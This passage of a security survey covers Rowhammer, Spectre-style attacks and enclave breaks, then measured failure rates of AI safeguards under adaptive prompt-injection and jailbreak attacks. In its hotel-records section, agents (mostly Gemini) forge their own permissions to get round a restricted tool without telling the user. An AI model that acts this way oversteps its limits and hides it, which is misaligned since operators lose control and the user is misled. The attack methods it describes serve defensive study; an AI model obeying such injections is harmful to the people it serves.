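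DDR5 chips also contain their own error correction. The ETH Zurich team said in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) that they had proved this does not stop Rowhammer.

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, which SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* describes as the largest DRAM manufacturer, so the result shows little about other companies' modules. Fifteen is also a small sample of SK Hynix's own modules. If only 82 per cent of them were vulnerable, all 15 modules in a random sample would still fail about one time in twenty. Tenable's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists SK Hynix modules made from 2021 to 2024 as affected.

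Refreshing memory three times as often stopped Phoenix but slowed the test computer by 8.4 per cent. AMD chose a different defence, according to Antipov (2026) in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*. Its new firmware by default changes how some Ryzen computers refresh DDR5. This may slow the computer and make manually tuned memory unstable. Owners can restore the old setting, but that removes the extra protection.

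### Error correction and graphics memory

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer works there too, on a single model of Nvidia card, the A6000. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that the researchers found eight bit flips across four sections of the card's memory. Such flips were enough to reduce the accuracy of another user's image-recognition model from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

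Nvidia recommended turning on ECC, which is optional on these cards and somewhat reduces their usable memory and speed. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks* reported that the attack failed once ECC was on. According to OSG (2026), a computing consortium that passed Nvidia's guidance to its members, ECC also stopped an attack called GPUBreach the following year.

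In 2026 another team tested 25 GPUs with the same type of memory, GDDR6, and found most of them vulnerable. Tom's Hardware reports that the team could not compromise cards with newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory.

In August 2026, Lin, Qu, Saileshwar and Aditya Rajeev published GPUThor, an attack that defeats ECC on four models of Nvidia workstation card. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the attack causes bit flips faster than ECC can correct them. With ECC on, the researchers recorded 387 double-bit errors, which the card detected but could not correct, and two triple-bit errors, which it miscorrected without warning. On all four models, an ordinary program could take full control of the host computer.

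ECC worked as designed, correcting one flip and detecting two. The argument that two flips are millions of times rarer than one depends on flips being independent, but an attacker who repeatedly disturbs the same small area causes several at once. Detection did not prevent harm either, because the uncorrectable errors on the A6000 forced a reset every two hours, which stopped every job on the card.

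ECC still makes the attack harder, and operators can treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a sign that someone may be trying it. Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with a feature that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. The researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. They say a complete fix needs new hardware.

It is unclear whether the server cards that trained many AI models are at risk. Neither Nvidia nor the researchers saw bit flips in the stacked memory those cards use. But The Next Web cites a report that the GPUThor paper says an attacker could still gain control of one such card, the A100.

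### How many computers in use are affected

Laboratory results are a poor guide to how common the problem is. According to a review of ten years of research, summarised by TU Graz, most studies tested only one system. In the larger studies, researchers chose the modules and used machines they understood well.

For *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) put seven published Rowhammer tools on USB sticks that run them automatically, handed out thousands at conferences and universities, and asked people to upload the results. Between December 2024 and June 2025 they collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped on 93 of the computers, or 11.3 per cent.

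Some people tested the same computer more than once, and the breakdown by type of hardware counts every test.

| Memory and processor | Tests | Tests with flips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, Intel | 286 | 80 | 28% |
| DDR3, AMD | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| DDR4, Intel | 365 | 43 | 12% |
| DDR4, AMD | 137 | 1 | 0.7% |
| DDR5, any | 83 | 0 | 0% |

The zero for DDR5 does not show that DDR5 is safe. None of the seven tools could attack it, and the study ended before Phoenix was announced. The collection also did not include ZenHammer, the first tool to work well on AMD processors. In more than half of the tests, the software failed to work out how the computer arranges data in its memory chips, and most of the tools cannot run without that information.

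Bit flips were more common in longer tests, appearing in 5 per cent of the three-hour tests, 11 per cent of the eight-hour tests and 31 per cent of the sixty-hour tests. The type of computer may explain part of that rise, since many of the sixty-hour tests ran on similar machines in the researchers' own computer rooms.

Heckel and colleagues consider their figure of 11 per cent a lower estimate and think better tools could raise it to between 20 and 40 per cent. That is reasonable for the share of computers with vulnerable memory. But 11 per cent may be too high for the share an attacker could exploit today, because the USB stick gave the tools memory settings that normally require administrator rights. The participants were also mostly students and technical people, whose computers may not be typical. These biases matter much more than chance, since the sampling error with 822 computers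 is only about two percentage points.

The figure is still far below Blacksmith's 100 per cent, mostly because the tests were automated. Blacksmith's developers adjusted their tool to computers they knew. In the user study, the tool had to run without help, and it found flips in 40 of the 299 tests it completed.

### Why a flip is not yet a compromise

A flipped bit helps an attacker only if it changes important data in a useful way. *ρHammer* (2025) measured how often that happens on two recent generations of Intel processor. On one, 61 of 892 flips (about 7 per cent) were exploitable, and on the other, 43 of 846 (about 5 per cent). Some of the unexploitable flips might have crashed the computer.

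Those percentages are less reassuring than they seem, because an attacker needs only one usable bit flip and each search took less than 40 seconds. Phoenix took 109 seconds to gain full control of a desktop computer with default settings.

The attacker must also be able to run code on the target. On a cloud server, this may only require renting space on the same machine, and researchers have triggered Rowhammer from JavaScript, which web pages can run. If the owner of a home computer has already installed a malicious program, Rowhammer is a less immediate concern than the other harm that program can do.

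Antipov wrote in October 2026 that no Rowhammer attack had been confirmed in a real incident. After twelve years of published research, that is evidence that criminals have found other methods easier. It is weaker evidence that no attack has ever happened, since a flipped bit looks much like an ordinary memory error and few investigators would look for an attacker. Confirmed attacks may also appear as tools improve. GPUThor reduced the time for one complete attack from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes, and its developers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026.

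Heckel and colleagues argue that an attack that works on 10 to 20 per cent of computers is enough to attract attackers. This depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who will accept any victim can try many computers and succeed on one in nine, but someone who needs a particular computer will usually fail, at least with today's automatic tools.

### Random refreshes and exact counts

Kim and colleagues proposed a defence in 2014 that uses chance against the attacker. Whenever a program activates a row, the memory controller refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability *p*. If a cell needs *N* activations to flip, the chance that it gets no extra refresh in time is

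(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *N* at 100,000, that chance is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. The attacker cannot improve the odds by studying the defence, because each refresh depends on a fresh random number. A trained classifier lacks this advantage because its mistakes stay in the same places, so an attacker can find them.

But the protection depends heavily on *N*. For the chip that needed only 9,600 activations, the same formula gives about 1 in 15,000, and an attacker can make many attempts a minute. Engineers can raise *p* to compensate, but this adds refreshes and slows the computer.

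Per-row activation counting, a newer addition to the DDR5 standard, gives each row its own exact counter, and the memory refreshes the row's neighbours before the count reaches a dangerous level. This removes the guesswork of target row refresh, which TRRespass, Blacksmith and Phoenix all defeated by making it misidentify the rows under attack.

This comes close to a real guarantee, because no cell flips if every cell can withstand more activations than the limit allows. Manufacturers have to establish that condition by measuring physical chips. If they set the limit from a sample, weaker cells outside the sample may still flip. Counting activations also doesn't measure how long each row stays open, so RowPress needs separate treatment.

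Owners of older memory modules and graphics cards cannot add counters to them, but they can refresh the memory more often, turn on ECC where it exists, or keep untrusted programs off the machine. GPUThor calls for similar counters, or codes that correct several errors at once, in future graphics memory.

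## Speculative execution and the isolation processors promise

Rowhammer lets a program change data without permission, and other hardware flaws let a program learn data it has no permission to read. Processors are supposed to prevent this by checking each memory request against the program's permissions, and strangers can rent space on the same cloud server because they trust that check. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two ways around it, Spectre and Meltdown, and related attacks have been published every year since.

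### How a discarded guess leaves a trace

Fetching a number from main memory takes a processor far longer than adding two numbers. Speculative execution avoids much of the waiting:

1. A program reaches a check, such as whether an index lies inside an array. The answer depends on a number that is still on its way from memory.
2. The processor predicts the answer from what happened at earlier checks and carries on as if the prediction were right.
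3. The number arrives. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards its results and takes the other path.
4. Whatever the processor fetched on the wrong path stays in the cache, so later reads of that data are faster.

If the processor fetched from an address that depended on a secret, the contents of the cache now depend on that secret too. An attacker who can time later reads may be able to work out the secret.

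Spectre v1 exploits a processor's wrong guesses about yes-or-no checks. Spectre v2 exploits guesses about indirect branches, where a program computes its next destination as it runs. Meltdown has a different cause, which *PerSpectron* (2026) identifies as late permission checks by the processor. A forbidden read produces an error only when the processor is ready to make the result final, and by then the forbidden value may already have affected the cache.

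None of this contradicted the processors' specifications. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. After a wrong guess, both end up as the manual requires, and in Meltdown the forbidden read still produces its error. The manual doesn't specify how long instructions take or what remains in the cache, which leaves designers free to build faster chips. In 2017 an engineer could have proved that a chip conformed to its manual, and the chip would still have leaked. Trujillo and Yan write in *TONTOU* that people at first regarded wrong guesses mainly as a performance issue.

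### Repairs that needed repairing

Manufacturers could not stop processors from guessing without making computers much slower, so most of their defences are designed to stop attackers from influencing the guesses. Trujillo and Yan describe how the defences against Spectre v2 and related attacks evolved.

| Defence | What got past it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's first method, which delays indirect branches | Research by Intel, 2022 | AMD adopted retpoline |
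| Retpoline, which replaces indirect branches with function returns | Retbleed, 2022 | Intel protected returns in one way and AMD in another, called jmp2ret |
| jmp2ret, which cleans the predictor on entry to the kernel | Inception, 2023 | AMD introduced saferet, which cleans it just before each return |
| saferet | Interrupt injection, 2026 | A Linux patch |
| Intel's separation of users' predictions from the kernel's | Branch History Injection, 2022, and Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | Restrictions on users' programs in the kernel, and later a processor update |
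| Restrictions on users' programs in the kernel | InSpectre Gadget, 2024 | Clearing or isolating the branch history on entry to the kernel |
| Clearing or isolating the branch history | Training Solo, 2025, and interrupt injection, 2026 | A new processor instruction after Training Solo |

Intel's security team found the weakness in AMD's first method while investigating a new attack on Intel's own processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finds Bug in AMD's Spectre Mitigation, AMD Issues Fix*. Customers had relied on that method since 2018.

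Some defences failed because of ordinary mistakes. Intel processors have a command that should erase all predictions about indirect branches, so that one program cannot influence the next. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) found that two processor designs kept some of these predictions because of a bug in the microcode, the low-level software inside the processor.

saferet failed because of a false assumption. It cleans the predictor, and the processor uses the predictor two instructions later, usually within tens of nanoseconds. Its designers assumed that an attacker could not interfere in between. But computers constantly pause their work to handle interrupts, such as signals from a timer, and ordinary programs can set timers. Trujillo and Yan showed that an interrupt in that gap can contaminate the predictor again.

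The researchers triggered wrong predictions on both Intel and AMD processors. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that Intel's newer, built-in protection held on one generation and failed on another, which suggests that a defence with the same name can differ from chip to chip. Cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt looks like a workable fix on AMD, but on Intel it might make the attack more reliable, because the attack there depends on the interrupt leaving the predictor in a consistent state.

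*SpecIBT* (2026) gives a broader list of reasons such defences fail, including poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions. Linux developers have spent years on these defences, but new attacks on the kernel still sometimes succeed.

This history weakens Willison's contrast between conventional flaws and prompt injection. A correct fix for SQL injection removes the cause, but the Spectre defences leave speculation in place and block only particular ways of exploiting it, so researchers keep finding new ones. Patching an AI model is similar in this respect. But engineers can still explain why each Spectre defence failed and test whether a repair blocks that attack.

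### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks differ greatly in which processors they affect and how quickly they extract data.

| Attack | Published | Processors affected | Bytes leaked per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection | May 2025 | Intel, 9th generation onwards | About 5,700 |
| VMScape | September 2025 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5, Intel Coffee Lake | 32 |
| Interrupt injection | August 2026 | AMD Zen 2 for the complete attack | 5.47 |
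| Spectre on RISC-V | August 2026 | SiFive P550, Xuantie C910 and C920 | 338, on the C910 |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Recent Intel processors | 8 |

*Branch Privilege Injection* exploits a delay in how Intel processors update their predictor. A user program's prediction can acquire the kernel's label if the processor switches to the kernel before the update finishes. The researchers read kernel memory on six generations of processor. Techzine reports that chips as old as the 7th generation may be vulnerable.

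VMScape crosses the boundary between a cloud customer's virtual machine and the server that runs it. Manufacturers had extended isolation to the predictor but left it incomplete, according to the researchers' explanation reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* reports that the researchers, with access to one virtual machine, could steal data that normally only the server's administrator can reach.

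Simpler or newer types of processor have the same problem. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that three commercial RISC-V chips are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants and that existing software defences do not transfer directly to them. The theorems Claude proved about 123 libraries concern RISC-V code, but a proof that a program never reads outside its buffer does not cover what the processor reads after a wrong prediction.

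Branch Target Reuse affects software that produces machine code while it runs, as web browsers do. When such software replaces old code, the processor correctly runs the new code but may keep predictions about the old. Those predictions can make it briefly start in the wrong place and skip a safety check. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes a complete attack on Linux and a partial one on Firefox. The attack failed against Oracle's GraalVM, whose strictest mode has specific protection against Spectre, because GraalVM's background work erased the old predictions before the attack could use them. VUSec does not consider this a fundamental obstacle.

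The table is not a full list. It omits Training Solo (2025) and *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025), which crossed privilege boundaries with every Spectre defence switched on. Including these and an attack on the company Cloudflare, there were at least four speculative attacks in each of the two years. The number also depends on how many research teams are looking for them.

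These are design flaws, so every chip with an affected design has them until its owner installs a fix, whereas Rowhammer's bit flips vary from one memory module to another.

A slow leak can still expose sensitive data. Copying 16 gigabytes of memory would take about a month with Branch Privilege Injection and more than 90 years with interrupt injection. But Trujillo and Yan needed only the file that stores a Linux system's password hashes (scrambled versions of its passwords), and they found it within 18 minutes in five of ten attempts.

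### A statistical defence at Cloudflare

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' programs on servers around the world. To save time, it puts thousands of customers' programs into a single process and uses the rules of the programming language to keep them separate. Web browsers gave up trying to stop Spectre within a process and moved different sites into separate processes. Cloudflare kept the shared process, made its clocks less precise, and added a detector that moves programs out of it if they show signs of a Spectre attack.

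The detector is a probabilistic safeguard. Its designers assumed an attack would be too slow to matter within a 30-second detection window. The best earlier attack leaked 120 bits an hour, or one bit in that time. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached 12 bits a second, or 360 bits in 30 seconds. They found more precise ways to measure time, and their program's network activity hid the pattern the detector was looking for. They stole a login token from their own test program on Cloudflare's live service with 99.16 per cent accuracy.

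Two of the five researchers work for Cloudflare, which had fixed the problem before they published. The company improved the detector and added memory protection that the processor enforces for each customer. It therefore no longer relies mainly on recognising an attack in progress.

### Costs, and use outside research

Recent repairs have caused little slowdown. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) puts the effect of its update within the normal variation between test runs. The defence against VMScape typically reduces performance by about 1 per cent, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. Each result measures only the slowdown that one repair adds to earlier ones, so it understates the slowdown from all the defences together. These results also exclude repairs that engineers rejected as too slow, such as blocking interrupts while the predictor is vulnerable.

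Criminals do not appear to use these attacks much. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) states that the company has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack of this kind on its processors. Cloudflare found no sign of exploitation over three years, according to The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack*. Neither statement is strong evidence that no attacks occurred, because these attacks read data without changing it and Cloudflare's detector had missed the researchers' attack. The lack of known cases is probably better explained by the greater ease of tricking people into revealing their passwords.

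As with Rowhammer, the risk is greatest where people run strangers' programs on shared machines.

### What the seL4 proof covered

The seL4 kernel shows what such a leak does to a sound proof. No one has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code, and one of its later theorems is about keeping secrets. In simplified form, write *s* ≈ *t* if two states of the modelled machine look the same to a particular program. The theorem then states that

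*s* ≈ *t* ⇒ step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*).

Suppose *s* and *t* differ only in the secret key of another program, which has no permission to communicate with this one. The two states look the same to this program now and, by the theorem, after every later step, so it can never learn the key.

The relation ≈ compares only what the model contains, such as memory and registers, and the model has no cache contents or clock. On a real processor, the two keys may leave different data in the cache, and the program may detect that one of its reads takes longer. The theorem does not exclude this because these differences do not appear in the model.

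The property proved for seL4 concerned storage channels, in which one program changes a stored value that another can read. Spectre, disclosed five years after the proof, leaks information through timing instead. The theorem is therefore still true, and Böhme goes too far in writing that Spectre "violates the verified property". Spectre did disprove the broader belief that seL4 keeps secrets on real processors.

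This differs from the Wi-Fi proof, where researchers had not noticed the gap. The seL4 researchers limited their claim to storage channels, and their 2012 warning about processor state gave users a reason to worry about hardware leaks six years before Spectre. But users could not tell from the warning how much data such leaks might carry, and Böhme points out that nobody foresaw how serious speculative execution would be. A list of assumptions can show where a guarantee might fail, but not how likely the failure is or how much damage it would do.

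### Protected virtual machines

Enclaves and protected virtual machines are meant to provide stronger isolation, keeping a customer's data safe even from the cloud company that owns the server. The processor encrypts the customer's memory and produces an attestation, a signed report that lets the customer check remotely which software is running.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat this protection. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, and therefore against the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. For TEE.fail, the attacker must control the operating system and place a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its slot. The attack takes about three minutes.

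AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside the threat model of its SEV-SNP technology. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" secure enclaves should withstand.

The attack did not break AMD's stated guarantee, because AMD had published the limit. But a customer who distrusts a cloud company will naturally expect protection from its technicians, who have physical access to the servers, as well as from its software. For that customer, the attack belongs in the last row of the table of assumptions, where an attacker can do something that the threat model rules out.

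In 2026 researchers also broke SEV-SNP with software alone, which AMD does promise to withstand:

- StackWarp, from January, affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. CISPA, the German research centre where it originated, reports attacks on login programs and encryption keys, and a microcode patch from AMD.
- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, redirected traffic inside the server so that the security processor set up the protection wrongly. They could then read and change a customer's memory and forge attestations.
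- Skyfall and Mior, from November, let a malicious host read protected data. Mior can also change it and forge an attestation.

AMD's first fixes for Skyfall and Mior were dated 12 August, but the company planned to give server makers the remaining firmware only in November and December. Customers then depend on those makers, and on the cloud company, to install it. Until the firmware is installed, forged attestations are especially harmful because the attestation is the customer's only way to check the server from outside.

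*CCX* (2026) presents a way to run programs written for Intel's enclaves unchanged on Arm processors. It concludes that it is nearly impossible to make absolute statements about protection from such leaks, because most hardware defences have proved insufficient over time. It favours designs whose defences engineers can update easily.

### Contracts for what hardware may leak

Some researchers want to replace the silence about timing with a formal contract, which lists everything a processor may reveal. Let C(*p*, *x*) be what the contract allows to leak when program *p* runs on input *x*, and let H(*p*, *x*) be what an attacker can actually measure. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of inputs,

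C(*p*, *x*) = C(*p*, *y*) ⇒ H(*p*, *x*) = H(*p*, *y*).

A programmer then has to prove only that C(*p*, *x*) is the same for every value of the secret. If so, the attacker's measurements are also the same and reveal nothing about the secret.

The contract also determines who must prevent a leak. If it allows a processor to reveal only the addresses a program uses on the correct path, chip designers must hide the effects of wrong guesses. If it also allows addresses from wrong paths, programmers must add barriers where a wrong guess could access a secret. At present, responsibility is often unclear. After Trujillo and Yan reported interrupt injection, AMD supported a software patch, Intel kept its existing guidance, which does not mention interrupts, and Arm replied that it does not "actively protect against" this type of leakage. The hardware manufacturers told VUSec that software should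 prevent Branch Target Reuse.

Researchers have proved that a few small open-source processors satisfy such contracts. Commercial processors have secret designs, so researchers can mostly only run random programs on them and look for violations, which can't prove that there are none. Arm and Intel promise that, in a particular processor mode, certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle, but this covers only a small part of what a full contract would.

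Work on the theory continues. *SCHERI* (2026) aims to make speculation provably secure for constant-time code on CHERI, a processor design that attaches limits to every memory address a program holds. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) approaches the problem from the software side, and *SpecIBT* presents a formally verified defence.

A contract is itself a specification, so it can omit something that matters. If H includes timing but not power consumption, a processor can satisfy the contract and still reveal secrets to someone who measures its power use. Similarly, a proof that saferet works in a model without interrupts could have been valid and still failed to cover the attack that defeated it.

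## Measured failure rates of AI safeguards

Cloudflare's detector seemed adequate until researchers designed a Spectre attack to evade it. Many published defences for AI models have failed in a similar way. Their developers tested them against a fixed list of attack messages and reported that almost none worked, but attackers who adapted to the defences later broke them.

An attack success rate depends on the safeguard, on how hard the attackers tried, and on whether the testers counted attempts or attacked cases.

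### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Their programs repeatedly proposed attack messages, scored the model's responses, and used the best messages to propose new ones. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

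| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted and untrusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
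| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a model a hidden test task that an injection should disrupt | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Several of these defences had looked strong in earlier tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on the same benchmark.

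Each attack was the product of a search, so these percentages do not mean that nearly every message gets through. Nasr and colleagues allowed the search a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their search program also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They tested different defences on different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71 per cent does not prove that it is the best of the twelve.

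On a selected subset of the tests, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human competitors 100 per cent. The human figure means that at least one person broke each defence, so it is a poor estimate of a typical attacker's success rate. But once an attacker publishes a working message, others can use it without searching for their own.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. They object to treating a good score on a fixed list of attacks as evidence of robustness, because no test can prove that a defence is secure.

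### One attempt and two hundred

Anthropic has published attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, which makes its figures easier to interpret. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites its results for Claude Opus 4.5, which the security firm Gray Swan tested with adaptive attacks. VentureBeat reports the figures from the system card that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

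| Model and setting | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, indirect prompt injection | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, with safeguards | – | – | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | – | – | – | 0% |

If attempts were independent, about 99 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.5 would succeed within 100 tries. The measured rates rise more slowly, apparently because some targets resist repeated attacks while others fail quickly. For Opus 4.6, the setting mattered more than the safeguards. With a graphical interface, the safeguards cut the rate of success within 200 attempts by only about a quarter. In the coding environment, no attacks succeeded even without safeguards.

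Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5 per cent of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.8 per cent against Fable 5, 2.6 per cent against Mythos 5 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. Anthropic had described the Mythos 5 result as the best yet on that benchmark before Opus 5 improved on it.

Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but the true rate of successful attacks could still be above zero. If attacks succeeded in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a random set of 129 would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The 15-attempt result also does not measure what an attacker could achieve in 200 attempts.

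OpenAI reports robustness as the share of attacks that fail. In October 2026 its GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection, where the attack arrives in the user's own message, and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, where it arrives in material the model reads while it works, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Direct attacks therefore succeeded 0.01 per cent of the time and indirect attacks 2.87 per cent, hundreds of times as often. An agent that reads email and web pages is exposed mainly to indirect attacks.

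A measured failure rate of zero can also mean that the test is too easy. The security company PromptArmor builds its benchmark from attacks it has found in real products and from long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* calls this the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits commercially from finding weaknesses that others miss, but if its claim is correct, Carbon's perfect scores on other benchmarks partly reflect which attacks those testers tried.

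### Safeguards against misuse

Unlike defenses against prompt injection, which protect a model's user, safeguards against jailbreaks have to stop the user. Developers measure these safeguards partly by how often they interfere with legitimate work.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass requests on certain topics, such as cybersecurity, to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The low rate limits the inconvenience to users, but it does not measure how many harmful requests get through, since a safeguard that missed all of them could also have a low rate.

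Anthropic's two current models follow the same arrangement. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A successful jailbreak of Fable could therefore give an unapproved user abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

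Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, which gives it safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. Newer models do not always handle such requests better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the website's instructions again helped.

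### The same attack on different models

Baig and colleagues' experiments with hotel records show how much failure rates can vary between models. In one part of the study, the agent worked for a manager who was entitled to see several hotels' records but was working on only one hotel. The agent's tool accepted a hotel name, and Baig and colleagues counted a failure whenever it returned another hotel's records. The table gives the number of failures for each of the three kinds of message they tried.

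| Model | Message claiming special authority | Instruction hidden in a guest's record | Ordinary-sounding request to compare hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A good score against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 mini followed no hidden instructions but obeyed every message that claimed special authority. Opus 5, which did very well in Gray Swan's test, resisted all 26 obvious attacks but handed over another hotel's records in all 18 trials that used an ordinary-sounding request.

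Those 18 responses may not have been mistakes. The manager was entitled to see the records, and a real manager might well want a comparison. A detector cannot determine from the wording alone whether such a request is legitimate, so Baig and colleagues want the server to decide.

The samples are small, so zero failures in 26 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 13 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini is not a flagship model. Even so, the differences between models are too large to be due to chance. A company could raise its failure rate from near zero to more than half by switching to a cheaper model, without changing its code.

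Adding a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's records also produced no failures in 33 trials of the ordinary-sounding request, but only with Claude and GPT-5.6. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent. When the researchers instead removed the choice of hotel from the tool, it never accepted a request for another hotel in 56 trials. But in 12 of those trials the agent got round the tool by forging its own permissions, each time without telling the user. Gemini forged permissions in 11 of 13 trials, GPT-5.4 mini in 1 of 13, and Claude and GPT-5.6 in none.

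Until a company signs the permissions so that agents cannot forge them, the failure rate of its deterministic rule depends on how the model behaves.

### A permission system under adaptive attack

Few researchers have put deterministic enforcement through the kind of test that broke the twelve defences. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against a list of permissions. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the permissions and can extend them as the agent learns more about its task.

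The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and worked on AgentDojo tasks in three simulated settings. The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the permissions, presenting the malicious action as a routine, authorised step.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
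| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. The researchers suspect that its politer wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. If so, the low figure partly reflects a weak attack. They used only one handwritten template, whereas Nasr and colleagues used programs to search for attacks that worked.

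Most of the office tasks only asked the agent to read and summarise, and the small model ignored the injected instructions even without Progent, so the zeros for office work don't measure the defence.

Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 per cent to 27.1 per cent, and it needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, but they call the result consistent with their hypothesis, not proof of it.

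### A permitted tool and a wrong amount

Progent did much worse in a benchmark that Amazon researchers published in November 2026. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that corrupt the task an agent is already doing instead of giving it a new one. In one case, a user asks the agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains false claims that would raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so the attacker only has to change the amount.

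The benchmark has 90 such cases in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. The researchers wrote 1,433 attacks and ran each one on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. These two are older than the models in the Gray Swan results, so the comparison between defences is more informative than the absolute rates.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
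|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

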